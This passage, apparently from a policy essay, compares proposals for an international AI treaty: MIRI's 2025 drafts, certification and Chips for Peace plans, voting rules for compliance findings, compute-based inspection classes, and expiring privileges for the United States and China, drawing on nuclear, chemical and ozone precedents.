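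Finke would also let members leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If an outsider started building one that quickly and a worried member gave notice the same day, the member would be free to respond when the data centre opened, whereas a twelve-month notice period would bind it for another eight months. MIRI's draft assumes that members would instead deny the outsider chips or, if necessary, destroy the data centre. The right notice period therefore depends on what members are willing to do to stop non-parties.

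The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a third plan for the United States and China. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls on the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Buteau interprets it as a case for a treaty on compute instead of voluntary promises by companies in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

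Guerreschi is campaigning for the United States and China to lead a treaty inspired by the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. That plan would have removed the Security Council veto over punishing violators and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. MIRI's November draft allows a veto, which may be why it is easier to imagine the United States and China signing it.

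*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that states develop AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks) through a joint project with a monopoly in law or in practice. One aim is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

Its preferred model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which each member's votes depended on its share of the system. The United States began with about 61 per cent, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped any one member at 40 per cent. The precedent is encouraging because a dominant founder gave up its majority. But satellites were spreading to other countries anyway, whereas a monopoly on AGI might make the leader's majority more valuable over time.

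### Certificates, chips and other earlier ideas

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organization should certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification.

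The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance, where international bodies assess how well states supervise their own industries. Any country could qualify by meeting the same standards. In an uncertified country, even careful companies would lose their export markets, which would give them a reason to lobby their government to meet the standards.

The penalty would be very uneven. Losing access to foreign markets would be ruinous for a small exporting country but tolerable for the United States, which has a huge domestic market and most of the compute. The penalty would also be weak at first, when few countries were certified. AI now contributes to so many products that customs officers would struggle to tell which goods the ban covered.

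Trager later helped write both the Oxford report on verification and *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which is more pessimistic than the 2023 plan. That paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and argues that some obstacles to verifying AI limits may have no technical solution. It recommends reconsidering an international monopoly, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

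Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) relies on control of the chip supply instead of market access. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries, and use that control to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The proposal is a framework, not a treaty text, and leaves seats, votes and amendments to be negotiated.

"Chips for Peace" takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. India's 1974 nuclear test showed the risk of such sharing. Chips may be safer to share because they are typically replaced every few years, so a supplier keeps some leverage. MIRI's draft uses the same incentive, offering supervised chips to members and denying them to outsiders, but it treats China as a partner of the suppliers rather than an outsider.

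Three other proposals specify duties in more detail than seats. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) applies one cap to everyone and leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations. It borrows principles from both the NPT, which sets different duties for nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the same duties for all members.

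*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes a general convention with separate protocols on urgent issues, including one on public safety and security. This structure would be quicker to agree on, but if the protocols were optional, states with the same status could have different duties, as they do under the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes giving a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause dangerous training. Countries with strong institutes would presumably dominate the audits. The strength of a country's institute is a better basis for influence than a permanent seat because a country can build an institute, though many could not afford one soon.

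### What comparisons with existing bodies show

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues compared international security agreements to draw lessons for AI and found that the governing bodies give extra weight to capable states. The seat counts show how far the two MIRI drafts depart from existing practice.

| Body | Seats set aside for leading states | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 13 of 35 | 37% |
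| OPCW Executive Council | 16 of 41 | 39% |
| MIRI draft, September 2025 | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The September draft is close to normal for a multilateral body, although it selects its five countries by their status in the UN. The November draft resembles the joint commissions of the American-Soviet treaties more than it does any multilateral body, where it has no counterpart. Unlike the November draft's body, those commissions did not make rules for other countries.

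Krawec (2026) maps 24 of the IAEA's verification tools to AI. The study sets aside the differences among safeguards agreements, so it shows which tools might carry over but not who would have to accept them. An AI inspectorate could adopt all 24 tools and still check its most powerful members least. Under IAEA safeguards, for example, Japan has to accept cameras and the United States does not, although the cameras would work equally well in both countries.

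### The plans compared

| Plan | Who may join | Do duties differ? | Who governs | Non-parties | How rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, September 2025 | Article III sets no condition | Article III is silent, apart from dues on a UN-based scale | Conference of all parties; council of 15 | Article III is silent | Council majority for technical limits; conference revises annexes |
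| MIRI draft, November 2025 | All states eventually; no accession article | Same limits, but the United States and China approve training | The United States and China, by consensus | No AI chips; possible sabotage or attack | The Council alone |
| Certification plan, 2023 | Any country that meets the standards | Same standards; military AI exempt | A new organisation certifies countries | Lose export markets, and possibly chips | Standards develop as states agree on risks |
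| Chips for Peace, 2024 | The United States and allies first | Shared commitments; chip suppliers have most of the leverage | Left open | Denied chips | Left open |
| Finke's scenario, 2026 | NATO states and China | One compute ceiling | A new organisation sets conditions for relaxing it | Members press them to join | The ceiling rises when the conditions are met |

Critics of MIRI's November draft object mainly on political grounds. They ask why a superpower would give up so much, and doubt that members could regulate countries that never signed. One of the drafters has replied that leaders would adopt the agreement only if they were already very worried about superintelligence, and that countries outside it would then have to choose between supervised chips and no chips. The drafter also expressed little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms. That choice over chips is a reason a small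 state might join, but it doesn't justify denying that state a vote on amendments.

Critics who prefer to let AI advance under tight control object to the draft's research ban because it would also slow AI safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. After two years, a training run at the compute ceiling could produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computation today. They are right that a compute limit alone would not restrain AI capabilities for long, but the ban gives the Council's two members great power over what scientists elsewhere may study.

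Trager et al. leave military AI, which may be the most dangerous kind, out of their certification plan. They argue that arms control would be slower and harder, and that civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for it. Excluding military AI was reasonable in 2023, but it would now leave a large gap because the same models serve both civilian and military users.

Chips for Peace would give China a strong incentive to build its own supply chain and then sell to everyone the coalition excludes. AI Frontiers adds a broader objection to denying countries AI on the grounds that it might help them build weapons. It argues that more physics PhDs would help them too, and nobody restricts advanced degrees for that reason. The comparison is weaker for the most capable models, which can do far more than one graduate and which anyone with enough chips can copy.

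Finke's four-month notice period could make the agreement fragile, because any member could leave that soon after giving notice. He accepts that large-scale monitoring of compute would weaken the case for such a short period, because members would notice a rival's build-up early.

The AI Futures Project has drawn criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the benefits of growth only if they avoid the risks.

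## Which design choices could prevent harmful inequalities?

Inspecting every member of an AI treaty equally would waste most of the effort, because a country with 170 advanced chips cannot do what a country with 12 million can. Negotiators therefore need a way to tell useful differences in treatment from harmful ones before they choose voting rules, classes and exemptions.

### Four questions to ask about a difference

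The older treaties suggest four questions about any difference in rights or duties:

- Does it follow from risk, meaning what a state could do with the material or chips it has?
- Does a public rule create it, or does the text simply name countries?
- Can it end without the consent of the states that benefit?
- Do the states being judged get a fair say, with a hearing and some influence over the rules?

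| Difference | Follows from risk? | Public rule? | Can it end? | Fair say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised small quantities protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the state decides to build a nuclear facility | Mostly; a few states have no vote in the IAEA |
| Later ozone deadlines for developing countries | Partly; it follows from low consumption | Yes | Yes, on set dates | Yes |
| The NPT's two classes | No | Yes, but no new state can qualify | Only if all five nuclear-weapon states agree | Partly |
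| India's 2008 trade exemption | No | No | No end date | No; India and Pakistan are both outside the Suppliers Group |
| American and Chinese approval of training in MIRI's November 2025 draft | Partly | No | Only if both agree | No vote for other parties |

A "no" in the table does not prove that a difference does harm. The third question probably matters most, because members can correct a mistake about risk or fairness only if the arrangement can change. The first question is the easiest to abuse, because governments disagree about what is risky and tend to see other countries as the source of risk.

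*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of IAEA safeguards as adequate, because nearly all states consented to them by treaty. But it rates their protection against domination as strained, because states without nuclear weapons have little power to contest how others enforce the rules, even if they freely agreed to them.

### Only inspected states vote on compliance

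Suppose an AI treaty has a 15-seat council that needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to find a member non-compliant. Nine council members vote for a finding and six vote against, including two that have refused inspection, so the finding fails by one vote.

If states that refuse inspection may not vote on compliance, 13 voters remain and a two-thirds majority requires nine votes. The same nine supporters then win by 9 to 4.

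| Vote of the full council | All 15 vote; ten needed | Refusers may not vote; nine of 13 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 6, both refusers opposed | Fails | Passes, 9 to 4 |
| 9 to 6, one refuser on each side | Fails | Fails, 8 to 5 |
| 10 to 5, both refusers in favour | Passes | Fails, 8 to 5 |

The last row shows that the rule can also protect an accused state, because two governments that accept no inspections could not decide the outcome against a rival that accepts them.

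*Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the OPCW's 41-member council acted against Syria in 2020 by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions. The decision needed 28 votes. Because the threshold counts all members, each abstention had the same effect as a vote against, and the decision would have failed if two supporters had abstained.

A lower threshold would be simpler. In the September 2025 draft that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, a 15-seat council makes most decisions by majority, so the 9 to 6 vote would pass with all members voting. But eight governments could then find against any state on weak evidence. The draft's article on the council also does not bar members from voting in their own cases.

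The ozone treaty limits an accused party's role in its own case. According to the *Non-compliance Procedure* of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a committee of ten elected parties examines possible breaches and makes recommendations, and the meeting of all parties decides. An accused party can join the committee's discussion, but under a rule UNEP also publishes, no party involved in a matter may help draft or adopt the recommendation. An AI treaty would extend this restriction to every state that refuses inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this, since only parties can sit on its council and all parties must accept inspection.

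*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) observes that states with nuclear weapons or Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI governance include mechanisms to prevent this. By contrast, MIRI's November draft, by Scher and colleagues, lets the United States and China each block a finding against themselves.

The rule needs a mechanical definition of refusal, or a majority could take away an opponent's vote just before a close decision. A state might count as inspected if its agreement is in force and it has turned away no scheduled visit in the past year. The inspectorate would publish a list of inspected states and freeze it on the day a case opened.

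### When the refuser is a leading AI power

Losing a vote might drive a powerful state out altogether. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models what that could cost. In its model, membership has a base value that grows as the agreement covers more of the activity it regulates. If the growth is proportional, then:

value of membership = base value + coverage × increase at full coverage

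In a simple example, membership has a base value of 1, an added value of up to 5 that rises in proportion to the share of the world's AI compute covered, and a burden of 3 from following the rules. At full coverage, each member gains 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, so if it left, coverage would fall to 28 per cent and each remaining member would get 1 + 1.4 − 3 = −0.6, making it better for them to leave too. If China left with its 10 per cent, the remaining members would still gain 2.5 on average, but the United States would be very unlikely to stay while its main rival trained AI without restrictions.

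The loss would be smaller if the departing state had been breaking the rules all along. In that case, coverage would already have been 28 per cent, and the state's departure would only have made this public. The other members would not know whether it had been breaking the rules, because it had kept inspectors out.

A narrow rule reduces the danger by letting a member that refuses inspection keep its seat, speak in every debate, and vote on the budget and new rules. The council could also separate the finding from the penalty, so that the 13 inspected members decide what happened and all 15 vote on sanctions. In the example, the finding would pass by 9 to 4, and sanctions could still fail on a vote of 9 to 6. This arrangement is unsatisfying and resembles the IAEA's dependence on the Security Council. But a public finding would at least let individual governments respond, and the arrangement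 gives a leading power less reason to leave.

### Classes based on current compute

A treaty could class states by the compute they currently hold and update the classes every year, since a permanent list of AI powers would soon be out of date. The Montreal Protocol similarly used each state's consumption of ozone-depleting substances per person. With such a treaty for AI, a state could leave the most heavily inspected class by giving up chips, whereas a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps that status even if it disarms.

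Choosing a threshold is difficult. A threshold defined as a share of the world's AI capacity would let danger grow unnoticed. One per cent of that capacity is about 171,000 H100-equivalents. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a state at the 1 per cent line could hold about 445,000 next year without changing class. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, so those chips could do what would take more than 1.3 million today.

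Lowering the threshold by a factor of three each year to match improvements in algorithms would avoid this, but only for a while. A threshold that started at 171,000 chips would fall to 16 in a little over eight years, and inspectors cannot watch every laboratory that has 16 chips.

A threshold set as a share of world compute would work for allocating seats and dues, which depend on relative weight. Inspection duties should follow an absolute threshold that members revise downwards. The treaty should also count chips that a state's companies rent abroad, or governments near the threshold would move their computing to a neighbour.

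### One agreement, with inspection scaled to risk

Every member could sign the same agreement, with inspectors' widest access rights in the main text. In the nuclear system, those rights came later, in an optional protocol that dozens of states still lack.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the IAEA's modest start as encouraging. The agency's first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its safeguards are now extensive. A modest start may be the only politically possible one for AI too. If so, an AI agreement should require that later improvements in inspection apply to all members after a set period, so that no state remains on the old terms.

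Inspectors can have equal rights of access in every country and still visit some countries more often than others. If 1,000 annual visits were distributed in proportion to compute, about 720 would go to the United States, 100 to China and 180 to all other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ceiling on inspections protects the largest industries, so an AI treaty should avoid a similar one.

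Obligations that scale with size can still be unfair. Scher and colleagues suggest that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, while owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into shared facilities. This makes sense for inspectors, but a university in a small country might lose its machine room while the world's largest sites stayed in place. Members could pay for such moves from a common fund, as developed countries do for new equipment under the ozone treaty.

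Inspectors with frontier AI expertise would be expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. That is small compared with what companies spend on chips, since each salary would buy only 16 H100s at 2025 prices. If the treaty relied on engineers lent by governments instead, most would come from the United States and China, which would also be the most inspected states.

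### Exceptions that expire

An exception should lapse unless members vote to renew it. The original small quantities protocol, by contrast, stays in force wherever a government does nothing.

Classified data centres are the obvious candidates for a temporary exception. A treaty could keep foreign inspectors out of military data centres for five years while members develop inspection tools that protect secrets, which Harack and colleagues think is feasible in about that time. The treaty could then require inspections using those tools. A state that benefits from the exception has little reason to hurry the research, so several members should run the research jointly.

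The drawback of a deadline is that it creates a crisis on a known date. Governments often let such deadlines pass, as they did with the destruction of Russian and American chemical weapons. An automatic penalty would help, such as suspending a state's vote on compliance if it misses the deadline, until it opens the sites.

### Leading powers inspect each other

The United States and China could allow each other the same number of inspections and the same access. Each would then have a reason to ask for enough access to catch the other cheating, but no more than it could tolerate at home.

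According to Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo argues that verification would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

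Harack and colleagues propose verification hardware in each country's data centres, as well as a separate data centre whose machines both countries have checked. The two countries could use it to examine evidence without revealing their secrets to each other.

Negotiators may be tempted to limit only what is easy to see. War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, draws this lesson from the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number of large data centres, which are visible by satellite, without restricting what the chips inside compute.

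Scher and colleagues mention harsher options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or they could move important data centres to third countries that could seize them if either power withdrew. These are among the few ideas that would penalise the United States itself for leaving. But a rival could also use such a switch in a crisis that had nothing to do with the treaty, so it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to one now.

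*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that some proposals consider two-party treaties more feasible in the short term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient for a technology developed worldwide. The two positions are compatible if the bilateral inspections feed into a wider system. American and Chinese inspectors could give their results to an international inspectorate. If the two countries missed, say, two scheduled rounds, the inspectorate would take over, a backup that New START lacked.

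Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let anomalies in power, chip or cloud data trigger inspections automatically. They say governments have not demanded challenge inspections when the suspected violator was backed by a great power. With an automatic trigger, a small state would not have to accuse a large one, but false alarms would lead to some unnecessary inspections. If inspectors monitored 1,000 sites and each site had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, they would make about 120 unnecessary visits a year.

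### Benefits for members, limits for outsiders

States with little AI of their own need a reason to accept inspection. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), mid-sized economies that adopt American or Chinese systems risk having the suppliers later restrict service, withhold the best models or impose poor terms, but they may fall behind economically and militarily without those systems.

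A treaty could promise members access to chips and models, and forbid suppliers to cut off that access unless the council has found a breach. Members could rely on this more than on a supplier's goodwill, given that Washington loosened one set of chip rules and tightened another within a year. It would also take a tool of foreign policy away from the United States, which would want something in return. If the terms are poor, mid-sized states could instead combine their own resources, which the *Blueprint* argues could allow them to challenge the leaders.

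Limits on trade with outsiders would add pressure to join. They are easiest to justify if they exempt outsiders that follow the rules anyway, as the Montreal Protocol does. Members of an AI treaty could sell chips to any outsider that accepted the same inspections as members, so the limits would depend on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

Penalties work only if honest states escape them. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* includes a probability that a state that followed the rules is sanctioned anyway. If, for example, sanctions make a state worse off by 5 units and an honest member has a 10 per cent chance of suffering them, membership is worth 0.5 units less. Holding a hearing and publishing the evidence would lower that chance, which would also make it easier to recruit members.

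None of this would put much pressure on the United States. Trade limits are a way to bring in everyone else.

### Rules that a few absentees cannot block

The Chemical Weapons Convention was set to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, and it had 87 parties when it did. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by specific named states, and it has not taken effect because some of them have not ratified it.

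For AI, negotiators might prefer to require ratification by states holding a certain share of the world's compute. At present, all countries other than the United States together hold no more than 28 per cent, so any higher threshold would give the United States a veto. A lower threshold could bring the treaty into force without the United States, leaving everyone else bound by limits on training.

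Splitting the treaty into two stages would help. Chip registers, the inspectorate and advance notice of large training runs could begin once any 40 states had ratified the treaty. The limits on training would bind members only once states with, for example, 80 per cent of compute had joined. The United States could still delay the limits, but it could not stop other countries from building the means to verify them.

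Scher and colleagues describe a similar progression, though they call it hypothetical. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of major training runs, while other countries disclosed information voluntarily. Binding limits would come later.

Amendments raise the same problem. The enlargement of the IAEA's Board has been stuck since 1999, and an AI treaty would go out of date much sooner, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. In MIRI's September 2025 draft, *Article XIV* lets a majority of the council change definitions and methods. For the main text, a third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the change, silence for 90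 days counts as acceptance, but a single rejection still blocks it. The November draft instead left amendments to only two countries.

The ozone treaty, the *Montreal Protocol*, has a better arrangement. Its parties can tighten the schedules for chemicals it already controls after six months' notice of the proposal, and these adjustments need no ratification. The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Adding new chemicals requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

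An AI treaty could treat changes to its training limits and chip thresholds as adjustments, and reserve amendments for new kinds of duty. To protect both states with few chips and states with many, an adjustment might need two-thirds of all votes and a majority of the ten largest holders of compute. States with few chips could not then impose rules on those with many, and neither the United States nor China could block a change alone. However, a state could be bound by a limit or threshold it voted against, which some legislatures would refuse to accept in advance.

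### Territories that cannot join

A treaty could open membership to any authority that controls chip factories or data centres, much as the World Trade Organization admits separate customs territories. That would give Taiwan a vote. If Beijing refused to accept this, the inspectorate would need explicit power to make technical agreements with non-member authorities, which would allow the nuclear-style arrangement that Scher and colleagues suggest.

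The inspectorate could also sign a contract directly with TSMC. Beijing might object less to a contract with a company, but TSMC could open only its own factories to inspectors.

Without a vote, Taiwan would need other protections. It should be able to object to individual inspectors, see the evidence against it, answer the council in person and take disputes to arbitration. The ozone treaty already separates the right to speak from the right to vote in its compliance cases, so giving a hearing to a territory without a vote would be only a modest change. Negotiators should settle these protections in the founding text, because agreement would be much harder once inspectors had reported a problem in Taiwan.

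### If leading states join only on privileged terms

The United States and China might reject most of these rules. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* found no clear precedent for major powers limiting a technology like AI, and the five nuclear-weapon states might have refused an NPT with equal terms. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join an AI agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests. A fair treaty without the United States would exclude most of the world's compute and could leave small states in more danger than an unfair treaty that included both leading powers.

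This objection justifies some privileges at the start, but they can be temporary and conditional. For the first six years, for example, the United States and China could hold permanent council seats and inspect each other's military data centres without international staff. Both privileges would lapse in the seventh year unless two-thirds of members, including a majority of those without privileges, voted to renew them. Either country would lose them earlier if it missed its inspections. The Intelsat satellite organisation shows that a dominant founder can give up its majority.

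A review date can fail to end unequal privileges, as the NPT's did in 1995 when its members made the treaty permanent. Members of an AI treaty might renew every privilege for fear that a leading power would leave. That power could also be much stronger after six years of AI progress, which makes its promise to accept equal terms later less believable. Granting privileges for only short periods would limit this risk, as would requiring the leading powers to give something up at the start, such as detailed information about where their chips are.

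Some privileges are safer to grant than others. A permanent seat without a veto takes little from the other members, and a five-year delay in inspections at military sites reduces their assurance somewhat for a known period. A veto over inspections of their own territory, or the power to amend the treaty without the other members' consent, would let the leading states make all their other privileges permanent. If they insisted on either, the remaining states would probably do better to settle for a smaller agreement on chip registers and notice of training runs, and leave limits on training for later.
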